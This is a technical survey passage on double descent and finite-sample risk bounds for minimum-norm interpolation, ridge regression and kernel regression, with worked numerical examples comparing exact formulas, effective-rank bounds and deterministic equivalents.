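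The two formulas also describe different quantities. The exact formula averages the risk over both the features and the label noise. The theorem by Hastie and colleagues holds the features fixed as drawn, averages only over the noise, and shows that the resulting risk tends to the limit with probability 1. The distinction hardly matters far from the threshold. With 40 samples and 80 parameters, the standard moment formulas for Wishart matrices give the variance part of the risk a standard deviation, across draws of the features, of about 5 per cent of its mean. The figure is 19 per cent at p = 50, and at p = 42 the standard deviation is infinite even though the mean is finite.

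At p = 41 the average error is infinite, but each dataset's error is finite, and half of the datasets have a variance part below 28σ². The average is infinite because of a few datasets in which one row nearly lies in the span of the others. At p = 42, about four datasets in five fall below the average of 40σ², and the limiting formula is closer to the median than the exact formula is. Simulated averages at such values of p are unreliable, because one extreme draw can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

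Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, show that this behaviour does not depend on normality. For fixed n and p, and independent features whose density is bounded and stays positive near zero, they prove that the probability of an excess risk above x shrinks like x^(−α), where α = (|p − n| + 1)/2. The mean is infinite when α ≤ 1, which again happens at p = n − 1, n and n + 1. At p = n + 2, α is 3/2, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite.

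Zhu and Lu show that away from the threshold, where p/n tends to γ ≠ 1, the probability that the interpolator's risk exceeds its limit by any fixed amount falls roughly like exp(−½|γ − 1| n log n). With a fixed ridge penalty, the exponent is of order n², so the interpolator has a much heavier tail. Both rates are asymptotic, and the theorem does not specify the lower-order terms.

### More data can hurt

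With p fixed, the excess risk given by the exact formula rises and then falls as n grows. Take p = 50 and r² = σ² = 1, so that always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. The excess risk averages 1.29 with 20 samples, 4.64 with 40 and 0.34 with 200. Going from 20 to 40 samples lowers the bias from 0.6 to 0.2 but raises the variance from 0.69 to 4.44. The excess risk falls back below its 20-sample value at 90 samples, and below that of predicting zero at 102.

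Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains that when a sample is added, the new row of X lies mostly in the span of the existing rows, with only a small component outside it. To fit the new label exactly, including its noise, the estimate needs a large coefficient on that component. In the example, a 40th sample has an average squared length of 50, of which 11 lies outside the span of the other 39 rows. For a 50th sample, only 1 lies outside the span of the other 49.

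In Nakkiran's simulations of a model with 1,000 features, r² = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, averages over 50 training sets of each size closely followed the limiting curve. For normal data, the Wishart calculation gives the trace term exactly, though he treats it as difficult at finite n. The resulting average excess risk falls to 0.19 at 900 samples, rises to 1.11 at 990, and does not drop below its earlier minimum until 1,054.

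These formulas give averages over datasets, but someone with one dataset may want to know whether collecting more data would hurt in their case. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives central limit theorems for the risk given the training data, including for non-normal features, and compares confidence intervals at different sample sizes. These theorems cover more distributions than the exact formula does, but they are asymptotic.

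Tuning the ridge penalty can prevent the harm caused by interpolation. For independent normal features of equal variance, *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves, at finite n and p, that the average risk of optimally tuned ridge regression never increases with more samples or more parameters. The proof depends heavily on equal variances. The paper also constructs a counterexample, with non-normal features and noise whose variance depends on the features, in which even tuned ridge regression gets worse with more data.

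### How many features to use

The formulas also answer the question in Breiman and Freedman's title, which is how many variables a regression should include. Breiman and Freedman concluded that the best number of features is a small fraction of the number of samples. Belkin and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on knowing which features matter. One of their examples has 100 candidate features, 40 samples, σ² = 0.04 and coefficients whose squares sum to 1.

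If the analyst adds features in random order, the average test error is 1.04 with no features, 1.26 with 10 and 0.67 with all 100, which is the lowest. If instead the squared coefficients fall as 1/j² and the analyst adds features in order of importance, the error reaches its minimum of 0.12 at 14 features, and using all 100 still gives 0.67. In this model, going past the threshold is best only if the analyst cannot tell the useful features from the rest.

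### An explicit inequality that needs 35,000 samples

Besides the average, Belkin and colleagues prove a concentration inequality, which says how far a single dataset is likely to stray. Every constant in it is explicit. Write γ for p/n and choose a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. For p above n, the bias part lies between r²(1 − (1 + ε)n/p) and r²(1 − (1 − ε)n/p), and the variance part is within a factor (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) of σ²n/(p − n + 1), with probability at least

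1 − 2exp(−nε²/12) − 2exp(−nε⁴(√γ − 1)²/(24((2 − ε)√γ + ε)²)) − 2exp(−n(1 − ε)²(√γ − 1)²/2) − 2n·exp(−n(γ − 1)ε²/24).

With ε = 0.5 the factor is three, which is a loose standard. Even so, for 40 samples and 100 parameters, the theorem's lower bound on the probability is about −45, which is uninformative. At the same ratio of 2.5 parameters per sample, the bound first becomes positive at about 6,500 samples, and it reaches 95 per cent at about 35,000 samples and 86,000 parameters.

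The variance part is exactly σ²n/(p − n + 1) times an F variable with n and p − n + 1 degrees of freedom. By this formula, it is within a factor of three of σ²n/(p − n + 1) for more than 95 per cent of datasets with 12 samples and 30 parameters, and for over 99 per cent with 40 samples and 100 parameters. The theorem cannot establish the factor-of-three bound in the 99 per cent case, which shows how much of its limitation comes from the proof.

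Nearly all of the bound's looseness comes from the second exponential, where ε appears to the fourth power. The proof bounds the noise term using the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of X, which measures how unevenly the sample covers different directions. At γ = 2.5 and ε = 0.5, the proof allows this squared ratio to reach 98, although it is about 20 in large samples. It then assumes the noise could be as variable as that worst case permits.

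The paper also gives a second version of the bound, which fixes the failure probability in advance and treats the sources of error separately. This is the explicit bound that gave 0.85r² + 0.98σ² for 1,000 samples and 5,000 coefficients. At γ = 2.5, it needs about 5,000 samples to guarantee with 95 per cent probability that the variance part is at most three times σ²n/(p − n + 1). That is an improvement, but still hundreds of times more data than necessary.

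### What exactness costs

The exact formulas hold above the threshold only if the features are normal, uncorrelated and have equal variance. Correlations change the result there because the minimum-norm fit depends on how the features are scaled. Below the threshold, normal features are enough as long as the model includes every relevant feature, because least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible linear transformation of the features.

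Part of the formula survives as a lower bound. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves that for p ≥ n the noise contributes at least

σ²n/(p − n + 1)

to the average excess risk. The result needs noise of variance at least σ² at every input, and features whose sample matrix has full rank with probability 1. It covers random Fourier features, polynomial kernels and random deep networks with smooth activation functions, provided that the inputs have a density. The bound is easy to motivate with the distances used above. After a transformation that gives the features uncorrelated unit variances, the average squared distance from one row to the span of the others is p − n + 1 for any distribution, and the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average.

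With 40 samples and 80 features, the bound is 0.98σ², and independent normal features achieve 1.03σ². At this size, no features that meet the conditions can therefore improve on independent normal ones by more than about 5 per cent. One step of Holzmüller's proof also implies that the exact variance for independent normal features, n/(p − n − 1), is a lower bound for correlated normal features.

There is no matching upper bound of this generality. In *Multiple Descent*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) keep n fixed and add features one at a time, starting from n + 8 standard normal ones. Each new feature is either normal or drawn from a mixture of three narrow bumps. By choosing the type and scale of each new feature, they can make the average excess risk rise or fall at every step, in any order. The smooth descent after the threshold is thus a property of the normal model, and n and p alone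 do not guarantee it. Chen and colleagues add that such curves rarely appear in practice without careful construction.

Another way to keep an exact formula is to change how the sample arises. Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney (2019), in *Exact expressions for double descent and implicit regularization via surrogate random design*, replace independent sampling with a scheme that favours samples whose rows point in different directions. Under this scheme, the average squared error of the coefficients has an exact formula for any covariance matrix. For n below p its variance part is

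σ² · (1 − α)/(p − n) · Σ 1/(s_j + λ_n),

where λ_n is the number that makes Σ s_j/(s_j + λ_n) equal to n, and α is the product of the ratios s_j/(s_j + λ_n). In simulations with 100 correlated normal features, the formula closely matched the error under ordinary independent sampling. Dereziński and colleagues prove that the two agree in the proportional limit away from the threshold, and conjecture that the difference shrinks like 1/p.

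Near the threshold the difference is large. With equal eigenvalues, 40 samples and 42 parameters, the surrogate formula gives 17σ², while independent sampling gives 40σ². Surrogate sampling makes nearly dependent rows rare, and these rows produce the large average under independent sampling. The formula is exact for surrogate sampling, which is not used to collect data, and approximate for independent sampling, which is the usual method.

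Random Fourier designs are a third case. The features are sines and cosines evaluated on a regular grid, and the model gets a random subset of the N grid points and a random subset of the N frequencies. Belkin and colleagues studied the noise-free version with more parameters than samples, and *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) adds noise and the case of fewer parameters than samples. It also corrects a detail of the earlier analysis, which assumed that every selection of rows and columns gives a full-rank matrix, an assumption that fails for N = 4, for example.

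The finite-size formula in this model is exact, but it contains the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the selected points and frequencies, which have to be computed for each draw. The error has a closed form only in the limit where N, n and p grow in proportion. Without noise, and with a total signal of 1, observing a quarter of the points and using half of the frequencies gives a limiting error of 1.25, which is worse than predicting zero. Using all the frequencies lowers it to 0.75.

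For general correlated features, recent work offers inequalities instead. Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design*, bound the excess risk at large γ by an unspecified constant times

r²s_1 + σ²(s_1/s_p)/(√γ − C)²,

where s_1 and s_p are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and C depends on the tails of the features. This makes the role of the spectrum easy to see, but the first term is never smaller than the excess risk of always predicting zero. The bound therefore limits the damage from noise without showing that the model has learned anything.

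## Finite-sample bounds for ridge and minimum-norm regression

Real features are correlated, so they vary much more in some directions than in others. For any spectrum s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ ... and any sample size, there are bounds, up to an unspecified constant factor, on how much noise enters the minimum-norm interpolator's predictions and how much signal it loses.

### Two effective ranks

When all the eigenvalues are equal, the bound by Bartlett and colleagues depends on the sizes n and p only through their ratio. In general, two effective ranks take the place of p. For each k, leave out the k largest eigenvalues and compute

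r_k = (Σ_{j>k} s_j) / s_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{j>k} s_j)² / Σ_{j>k} s_j².

If the m eigenvalues after the first k are equal, the effective ranks r_k and R_k both equal m. Both ranks are lower when the eigenvalues are unequal. For example, one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 give r_0 = 2 and R_0 ≈ 4, although there are 101 directions. R_k is always at least r_k and at most r_k². The rank r_k is unrelated to r² = ‖β‖².

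The cut-off k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1. It separates a few strong directions from a long tail of weak ones. For normal noise, the part of the excess risk due to noise is at most

c · log(1/δ) · σ² · (k*/n + n/R_k*)

with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as k* is below a fixed fraction of n and log(1/δ) is below n/c. There is a matching lower bound, because the average excess risk is at least (σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_k*). If k* is larger than that fraction of n, or if no k qualifies, the average excess risk is at least σ²/c. The theorem assumes that the features become independent after a rotation and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, up to a scale factor.

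The part due to missing signal is at most

c · ‖β‖² · s_1 · max{√(r_0/n), r_0/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)}.

This is small only if the sum of all the eigenvalues is small compared with n times the largest one. So the tail must contain enough eigenvalues to have a high effective rank, but their sum must be small.

### Where the noise goes

Each row of X has a strong part, with k* coordinates, and a weak part v_i. If there are very many weak directions, the weak parts of different rows are almost perpendicular, and their squared lengths are all close to S = Σ_{j>k*} s_j. The interpolator can therefore fit the noise ε_i in sample i by adding roughly (ε_i/S)v_i to its coefficients, which barely affects the fit at the other samples.

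A new point with weak part v_0 is also almost perpendicular to v_i. Its prediction changes by (ε_i/S)·v_iᵀv_0, and the mean square of v_iᵀv_0 is Σ_{j>k*} s_j². Adding up the contributions of the n samples gives

σ² · n · Σ_{j>k*} s_j² / S² = σ²n/R_k*.

The strong directions behave as in an ordinary regression with k* coefficients and n samples, which contributes about σ²k*/n.

Harmless interpolation needs many more parameters than samples because n/R_k* must be small and R_k* cannot exceed the number of weak directions. With 1,000 samples, reducing n/R_k* to 0.01 requires at least 100,000 weak directions.

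### Ten strong directions and many weak ones

Suppose n = 1,000 and there are ten eigenvalues of 1 and 100,000 of 0.001. The rank r_k is at most 110 for k below 10, and r_10 is 100,000, so k* = 10 for any b up to 100. R_10 is also 100,000. If we set c = 1 and omit the factor log(1/δ), the noise bound is (0.01 + 0.01)σ² = 0.02σ².

If the small eigenvalues are replaced with 2,000 of 0.05, their sum is still 100, but both ranks fall to 2,000 and the expression gives (0.01 + 0.5)σ² = 0.51σ². This value is too low, because Holzmüller's lower bound for the noise part, σ²n/(p − n + 1), applies here with p = 2,010 and gives 0.99σ². The true constant must therefore be about 2 or more.

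Because c is unknown, the theorem does not show that the noise error for the first spectrum is below 0.02σ². Even showing that it is below σ² would require c to be less than 50. The theorem proves that the first spectrum is better than the second only if the upper bound for the first, 0.02cσ², is below the lower bound for the second, 0.51σ²/c, which requires c to be less than about 5. If the constant b exceeds 2, no cut-off exists for the second spectrum, and the theorem shows only that the average excess risk is at least σ²/c.

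The theorem is more useful for scaling. Its constants are the same for every spectrum, so the upper and lower bounds on the tail's contribution both fall tenfold if the number of weak directions rises tenfold while the sum of their eigenvalues stays the same.

### Positive and negative penalties

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, extended the bounds to ridge regression and tightened the signal part. Their upper bound does not need independent features, but it does need the tail's contribution to XXᵀ to have eigenvalues of similar size. The result is easiest to read in terms of a total penalty,

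Λ = λ + (1/n) Σ_{j>k*} s_j,

where k* is now the smallest k at which Λ reaches a constant times s_{k+1}. Let β_j be the coefficient along the jth eigenvector. Up to a constant, the excess risk is at most

Λ² Σ_{j≤k*} β_j²/s_j + Σ_{j>k*} s_jβ_j² + σ²[k*/n + (1/n) Σ_{j>k*} (s_j/Λ)²].

The first term is the signal lost in the strong directions because the penalty shrinks the estimates there. The second is all of the signal in the weak directions, which the method does not learn, and the third is noise. Under stronger assumptions, including independent features, Tsigler and Bartlett prove a matching lower bound for λ ≥ 0, averaged over random signs of the coefficients.

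The formula for Λ shows that the weak directions act as a ridge penalty even when λ is zero. This penalty is 100/1,000 = 0.1 in both spectra above. If all the signal is in the strong directions, the bound on the interpolator's bias is 0.01‖β‖², with the constant set to 1. The earlier bound by Bartlett and colleagues gives 0.33‖β‖² for the first spectrum.

A positive explicit penalty adds to the built-in penalty, and a negative one cancels part of it. The table gives the bound for four cases, again with constants set to 1 and all the signal in the strong directions.

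| Weak directions | λ | Λ | Signal lost | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of 0.001 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01‖β‖² | 0.02σ² |
| 100,000 of 0.001 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025‖β‖² | 0.05σ² |
| 2,000 of 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01‖β‖² | 0.51σ² |
| 2,000 of 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04‖β‖² | 0.135σ² |

A negative penalty is safe only if the matrix XXᵀ + nλI stays positive definite. For normal features, the 100,000 weak directions contribute a matrix whose eigenvalues run from about 81 to 121, so subtracting 50 leaves them all at about 31 or more. According to the table, the negative penalty then helps once ‖β‖² exceeds 4σ². Tsigler and Bartlett show that, for spectra of this shape, the upper bound with a negative penalty can lie below the lower bound for λ = 0. This requires low noise and many weak directions. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez had earlier proved a similar result for a single strong direction.

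When the eigenvalues fall quickly, a tiny positive penalty makes a large difference. If s_j = e^(−0.1j), then r_k is about 10.5 for every k, so no cut-off exists when the sample is large. The interpolator's expected excess risk is then at least σ²/c, however much data there is. With 1,000 samples and a penalty of λ = 0.00004, Tsigler and Bartlett's bound is about 0.11σ² for the noise and at most 0.00004‖β‖² for the signal, up to constants.

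### Ridge regression and gradient descent

Stopping gradient descent early is another way to avoid fitting the noise. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compared this with ridge regression one problem at a time. If gradient descent starts at zero and takes t steps of size η, 1/(ηt) plays the role of λ in the bound above. They prove that for every λ there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The constant depends on the tails of the features and on an upper bound on the signal-to-noise ratio. Ali and colleagues had already proved this with a constant of 1.69 for the special case where β has no preferred direction.

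Ridge regression, by contrast, can be worse than gradient descent by a power of n, even with the best λ. Suppose the eigenvalues fall like 1/j² and the signal is so concentrated in the high-eigenvalue directions that Σ β_j²/s_j³ is bounded. The worst-case excess risk of ridge regression then falls no faster than n^(−0.8), while that of gradient descent falls like n^(−0.89). The two rates differ by a factor of only about 1.8 at a thousand samples and 3.4 at a million, so the unspecified constants could easily hide the difference.

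Gradient descent cannot remove the built-in penalty of the weak directions either. Wu and colleagues construct a noiseless example with one eigenvalue of n^(−0.9) and at least n² tiny ones that sum to about 1. The true coefficient on the strong direction is n^0.45, so always predicting zero has an excess risk of 1. The built-in penalty is 1/n, so the first term of the bound is n^(−2) · n^0.9 · n^0.9 = n^(−0.2), which is about 0.25 at a thousand samples and 0.06 at a million. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order for gradient descent at every stopping time. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which uses each sample once, has an excess risk of order (log n)/n on the same problem.

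### Benign overfitting as a limit

Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all tend to zero, so the term does not apply to a single dataset. The first spectrum above looks harmless at 1,000 samples. But if the 100,010 features stay fixed, Holzmüller's lower bound on the noise part rises to 0.11σ² at 10,000 samples and to σ² at 50,000. For overfitting to remain benign, the number of weak directions has to grow faster than the number of samples.

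A spectrum that does not change with n can be benign only if it has infinitely many eigenvalues that decay nearly as slowly as a finite sum allows. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the spectrum s_j = 1/(j^α · log^a(j + 1)) is benign only when α = 1 and a > 1. If α is larger, the tail is too light to spread the noise, and if α is smaller, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum. They regard this case as unusual, and see a high but finite dimension that grows faster than n as the typical setting for benign overfitting.

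Even where a fixed spectrum is benign, convergence can be extremely slow. Cheng and Montanari work out the case s_j = 1/(j(1 + log j)^a) with the penalty λ = ν/(n(log n)^(a−1)), where ν > 0 is fixed. The noise part is then approximately

σ²/(C log n), with C = ν + 1/(a − 1).

For a = 3 and ν = 1/2, C is 1, and the formula gives 0.145σ² at a thousand samples and 0.072σ² at a million. Halving the noise error requires squaring the sample size, and reducing it to 0.01σ² would take about 10^43 samples. Cheng and Montanari's numerical results for the interpolator itself show the same slow decline.

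A spectrum with s_j = 1/j^1.1 is not benign, because the interpolator's excess risk tends to 0.1σ². The excess risk in the benign example above falls below that level only after about 22,000 samples. So at the sample sizes used in many studies, a non-benign spectrum can give a smaller error than a benign one.

### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the limit of their excess risk as n grows. Overfitting is benign if this limit is zero, tempered if it is a positive constant, and catastrophic if it is infinite. In classification, where the error rate cannot be infinite, overfitting is catastrophic if the method does no better than random guessing in the limit.

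They apply this to kernel regression without a penalty. Two common kernels, the Laplace and the Gaussian, measure how similar two inputs are. The Laplace kernel decays exponentially with the distance between the inputs, and the Gaussian kernel decays exponentially with the squared distance.

| Eigenvalues | Example | Limit of the excess risk | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(j log^a j), a > 1 | no well-known kernel in fixed dimension | 0 | benign |
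| 1/j^α, α > 1 | Laplace kernel, α = (d + 1)/d | (α − 1)σ² | tempered |
| j^(−log j) or faster | Gaussian kernel | infinite | catastrophic |

For the Laplace kernel with d-dimensional inputs, the limit is σ²/d. The method is therefore never benign in a fixed dimension, but with 100 dimensions the limit would be only 0.01σ².

Mallinar and colleagues derived the limits from an approximate risk formula, obtained with methods from physics, that treats the kernel's features as independent normal variables. They note that this needs checking for each kernel. The check is easy for the Laplace kernel in one dimension, where the interpolator approaches straight lines between neighbouring points as the number of samples grows. The noise in the prediction has variance σ²((1 − t)² + t²) at a fraction t of the way between two points, which averages (2/3)σ² over the gap. The formula gives σ² for d = 1,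 so it identifies the right type of overfitting but is 50 per cent too high.

A sample of realistic size may not reveal the type of overfitting. When Mallinar and colleagues trained the Gaussian kernel on pure noise, increasing the input dimension raised the sample size at which the error began to diverge, so a catastrophic method can look well behaved on any dataset collected in practice. They also trained neural networks on image datasets with some labels deliberately flipped. As the training set grew, the test error of networks that fitted every label levelled off above the best possible value, while networks that stopped training early came close to it. Classifying the networks from these results requires extrapolating from finite training sets, because the types are defined by a limit that no experiment can reach.

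### Why interpolation fails in a fixed dimension

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) gave the earliest proof that minimum-norm interpolation with a standard kernel can be inconsistent, in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*. They showed that, in any fixed odd dimension, the excess risk of the Laplace kernel's minimum-norm interpolator stays above a positive constant regardless of sample size. Their lower bound shrinks as the dimension rises.

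Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) extended the result with a geometric argument in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*. They measure a function's complexity by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of the function and its derivatives up to some order. The Laplace kernel corresponds to such a norm. In d dimensions, n random points are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. An interpolator must fit every noisy label, and returning to the true function within a much shorter distance would take a sharp spike with a large norm. A low-norm interpolator therefore stays wrong throughout a small ball around each badly labelled point. Each ball has a volume of order 1/n, and a fixed share of the n points have bad labels, so together the balls cover a fixed fraction of the space.

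The argument also applies to interpolators whose norm is within a factor M of the smallest possible. In three dimensions, with the Sobolev norm that matches the Laplace kernel, the excess risk is at least a constant times M^(−6), so allowing twice the minimum norm weakens the lower bound by a factor of 64. The bound is a finite-sample result that holds with probability 1 − ε once n exceeds a polynomial in 1/ε, but neither the constant nor the polynomial is explicit. Some interpolators with a less smooth kernel avoid this lower bound. Karhadkar and colleagues report that Haas and colleagues showed that kernel interpolation can be consistent in a fixed dimension if the kernel's bandwidth is chosen appropriately.

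### Uniform convergence for interpolators

The bounds on ridge regression rely on a formula for the fitted coefficients. Uniform convergence needs no such formula, but the VC bound for 5,000 coefficients and 1,000 samples came to 590 per cent. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, obtain a much better bound for normal features by limiting the length of the coefficient vector instead of the number of coefficients, and by considering only vectors within that limit that fit the training data exactly.

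They measure the size of a set of vectors by its Gaussian width. This is the average, over random standard normal vectors H, of the largest value of |sᵀH| for any s in the set. A set that extends far in many directions has a large width. For the coefficient vectors of length at most B, once rescaled by the spread of the data in each direction, the width is at most B√tr(Σ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every interpolating b of length at most B then satisfies

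test error ≤ (1 + τ) · B² · tr(Σ)/n,

where τ is at most a constant times (log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4). The result requires B to be at least ‖β‖ and n to be at least a constant times log(1/δ). It bounds the full test error, including σ².

The leading constant of 1 is essential. Suppose the data have the first spectrum and no signal, so the responses are pure noise. The shortest interpolator has a squared length of about σ²n/S = 10σ², where S = 100 is the sum of the small eigenvalues. A refined version of the bound uses S in place of tr(Σ) and, apart from the correction factors, gives 10σ² · 100/1,000 = σ², the lowest test error any method could achieve. With a leading constant of 2, the bound would be 2σ², and no amount of data could bring it down to σ². Earlier bounds of this form covered more general data but had large constants and logarithmic factors.

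The bound covers every interpolator of a given length, so it also applies to training procedures that only approximately find the shortest one. In the pure-noise example, an interpolator 10 per cent longer than the shortest has a test error of at most about 1.21σ².

With signal present, the bound for the minimum-norm interpolator becomes

(σ + ‖β‖√(S/n))²,

again apart from correction factors that tend to 1. For ‖β‖ = σ, this is 1.73σ² with the first spectrum. Tsigler and Bartlett's expression with a constant of 1 gives about 1.03σ², and predicting zero gives 2σ² if all the signal is in the strong directions. So a sharp leading constant does not guarantee a tight bound at a particular sample size.

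The correction factors are a more serious obstacle at n = 1,000. The main theorem by Koehler and colleagues contains a constant that they prove to be at most 66, and the theorem requires

66 · (√(log(1/δ)/n) + √(k/n)) ≤ 1

if the constant is that large, where k is the number of strong directions treated separately. At 95 per cent confidence, this takes about 13,000 samples with k = 0 and about 104,000 with k = 10.

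The assumptions are also narrow. The features must be exactly normal, though with any covariance matrix, and the response must be a linear function of them plus independent noise with normal or similarly light tails. The model needs at least as many parameters as samples, and the bound does not cover ridge regression with a positive penalty, which leaves some training error. Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why a bound this sharp should fail for other distributions, but their proof depends on a comparison theorem for normal random matrices. Within the normal model, the method extends to other norms and gives consistency results for basis pursuit, which picks the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients and has no closed formula.

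## Finite-sample approximations for linear, kernel and random-feature ridge regression

The effective-rank bounds hold at any sample size, but their constants are unknown. The limit theorems have explicit constants, but they describe a sequence of problems to which the actual dataset may not belong. Newer results give an explicit formula, called a deterministic equivalent in random matrix theory, that approximates the test error using n, the penalty, the spectrum and the target. They also bound how far the true test error, which varies with the random sample, can be from this approximation at a finite n.

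### The effective penalty

On average over the noise, ridge regression on n samples shrinks the coefficients about as much as ridge regression on unlimited data would with a larger penalty. This larger penalty, the effective regularisation λ*, solves

n(1 − λ/λ*) = Σ s_j/(s_j + λ*).

The fraction s_j/(s_j + λ*) is the share of the jth coefficient that the method recovers on average. It is close to 1 for directions with eigenvalues far above λ* and close to 0 for those far below. For the minimum-norm interpolator, λ is zero and the left-hand side is n, so the recovered shares add up to n.

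The equation comes from leaving out one sample at a time. Fit the other n − 1 samples, and let e_i be the miss on sample i. A standard identity shows that the full fit misses the same sample by e_i/(1 + t_i), where

t_i = x_iᵀ(X₋ᵢᵀX₋ᵢ + nλI)⁻¹x_i

and X₋ᵢ is X without row i. The vector x_i is independent of the matrix in the middle. For well-behaved features, t_i therefore stays close to an average t that is the same for every sample. Shrinking every miss by the factor 1 + t has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 1 + t, so λ* = λ(1 + t). Replacing XᵀX with nΣ/(1 + t) in the definition of t then gives

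t/(1 + t) = (1/n) Σ s_j/(s_j + λ*),

which is the equation for λ*, since t/(1 + t) = 1 − λ/λ*. As λ goes to zero with p above n, t grows without limit but λ(1 + t) tends to a positive number. The step that needs a proof is the closeness of t_i to t, and most of the assumptions in the theorems serve to secure it.

Write D for the sum of the squared shares, Σ (s_j/(s_j + λ*))². The formulas for the two parts of the excess risk are

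bias = n/(n − D) · λ*² Σ s_jβ_j²/(s_j + λ*)²,

variance = σ²D/(n − D).

If all the eigenvalues equal 1 and λ is zero, then λ* = γ − 1, where γ = p/n, and D = n/γ. The bias and variance formulas become r²(1 − 1/γ) and σ²/(γ − 1), the limits for independent features of equal variance.

### An equivalent problem with direct observations

Cheng and Montanari interpret the formulas through a much simpler regression problem, in which there is no random matrix X. For each direction j, the analyst observes one number,

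z_j = √s_j · β_j + (ω/√n)g_j,

where the g_j are independent standard normal variables. Ridge regression with penalty λ* then estimates β_j as √s_j · z_j/(s_j + λ*). Its excess risk is

R = λ*² Σ s_jβ_j²/(s_j + λ*)² + ω²D/n.

The noise level ω² in this problem equals the full test error, σ² + R. Substituting this into the equation and solving for R gives the sum of the bias and variance formulas, both of which contain the factor n/(n − D).

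The equivalence explains that factor. The fitted model's errors, whether from lost signal or fitted noise, act as further noise when the method estimates the other coefficients. The factor has little effect when D is small compared with n and becomes large near the interpolation threshold.

Cheng and Montanari explain that the simple problem cannot be derived by multiplying y by a suitable matrix so that each direction gets its own noisy observation. The resulting noise need not be equally strong in all directions, and its level does not match ω, which depends on λ.

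### The two-part spectrum again

We can use the formula to settle the example that the effective-rank bounds left open. The example has 1,000 samples, ten eigenvalues of 1 and a tail of weak directions whose eigenvalues sum to 100. All the signal is in the ten strong directions. The table compares the formula with the Tsigler–Bartlett bound, whose constants are set to 1.

| Weak directions | λ | λ* | Bias, formula | Bias, bound | Variance, formula | Variance, bound |
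|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of 0.001 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.0084‖β‖² | 0.01‖β‖² | 0.018σ² | 0.02σ² |
| 2,000 of 0.05 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.0047‖β‖² | 0.01‖β‖² | 1.00σ² | 0.51σ² |
| 2,000 of 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.026‖β‖² | 0.04‖β‖² | 0.11σ² | 0.135σ² |

In the first row, the interpolator recovers 91 per cent of each strong coefficient and 1 per cent of each weak one, so D is 18 and the factor n/(n − D) is 1.02. With 2,000 weak directions, it recovers about half of each weak coefficient, which raises D to 500 and the factor to 2. The bound leaves out this factor, so it gives half the variance that the formula does. The noise level in the equivalent problem is about 2σ², and half of it comes from the model's own errors.

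The omission also makes the bound underestimate the benefit of a penalty. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 divides the variance bound by about four, but the value from the formula by about nine.

The formula also shows how large a penalty must be to reduce the variance substantially when the eigenvalues fall steadily. For s_j = 1/j², Cheng and Montanari's results imply that the variance tends to σ² without a penalty. A penalty equal to the nth eigenvalue, 1/n², lowers the limit to 0.62σ². Penalties ten and a hundred times as large lower it to 0.24σ² and 0.08σ².

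### How far the formula can be from the truth

Hastie and colleagues proved an early finite-sample error bound, for the minimum-norm interpolator with correlated features. The bias differs from its formula by at most C‖β‖²n^(−1/7), and the variance by at most Cn^(−1/7), with probability at least 1 − Cn^(−D′) for any chosen D′. The features must become independent after a linear transformation, and all their moments must be finite.

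The constant C depends on D′, the moments and a number M. Every eigenvalue must be above 1/M and at most M, and the ratio p/n must lie between 1/M and M and differ from 1 by at least 1/M. So the spectrum with 100,000 weak eigenvalues of 0.001 needs an M above 1,000. Hastie and colleagues do not say how fast C grows with M.

They do not think the exponent 1/7 is the best possible, and for ridge regression with a fixed positive penalty they obtain the expected order of n^(−1/2). But both errors are additive, which is a problem when the excess risk is small. At n = 1,000, n^(−1/7) is 0.37, so even with C = 1 and σ² = 1 the allowed error is 20 times the variance of 0.018 in the first row of the table.

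Cheng and Montanari therefore bound the relative error. In the proportional regime with a fixed positive penalty, the true variance is within a factor 1 ± O(n^(−1)) of its formula and the true bias within 1 ± O(n^(−1/2)). These rates omit a factor of log⁸n, which is about five million at n = 1,000, and an arbitrarily small power of n. The hidden constants depend on the bounds on the eigenvalues, p/n and the penalty, on the tails of the features, and on the chosen failure probability, but not on β or σ².

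Cheng and Montanari state that both exponents are optimal. The variance is a sum over all the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix, and their random fluctuations largely cancel in such sums. The bias depends on that matrix through the single direction β, so fluctuations cancel less.

These quantities are averages over the label noise for a given X. The excess risk for a single dataset also depends on its particular noise. At 1,000 samples, that noise alone changes the risk by several per cent, as the exact F distribution for normal features shows, so the n^(−1) rate does not hold for the excess risk of a single dataset.

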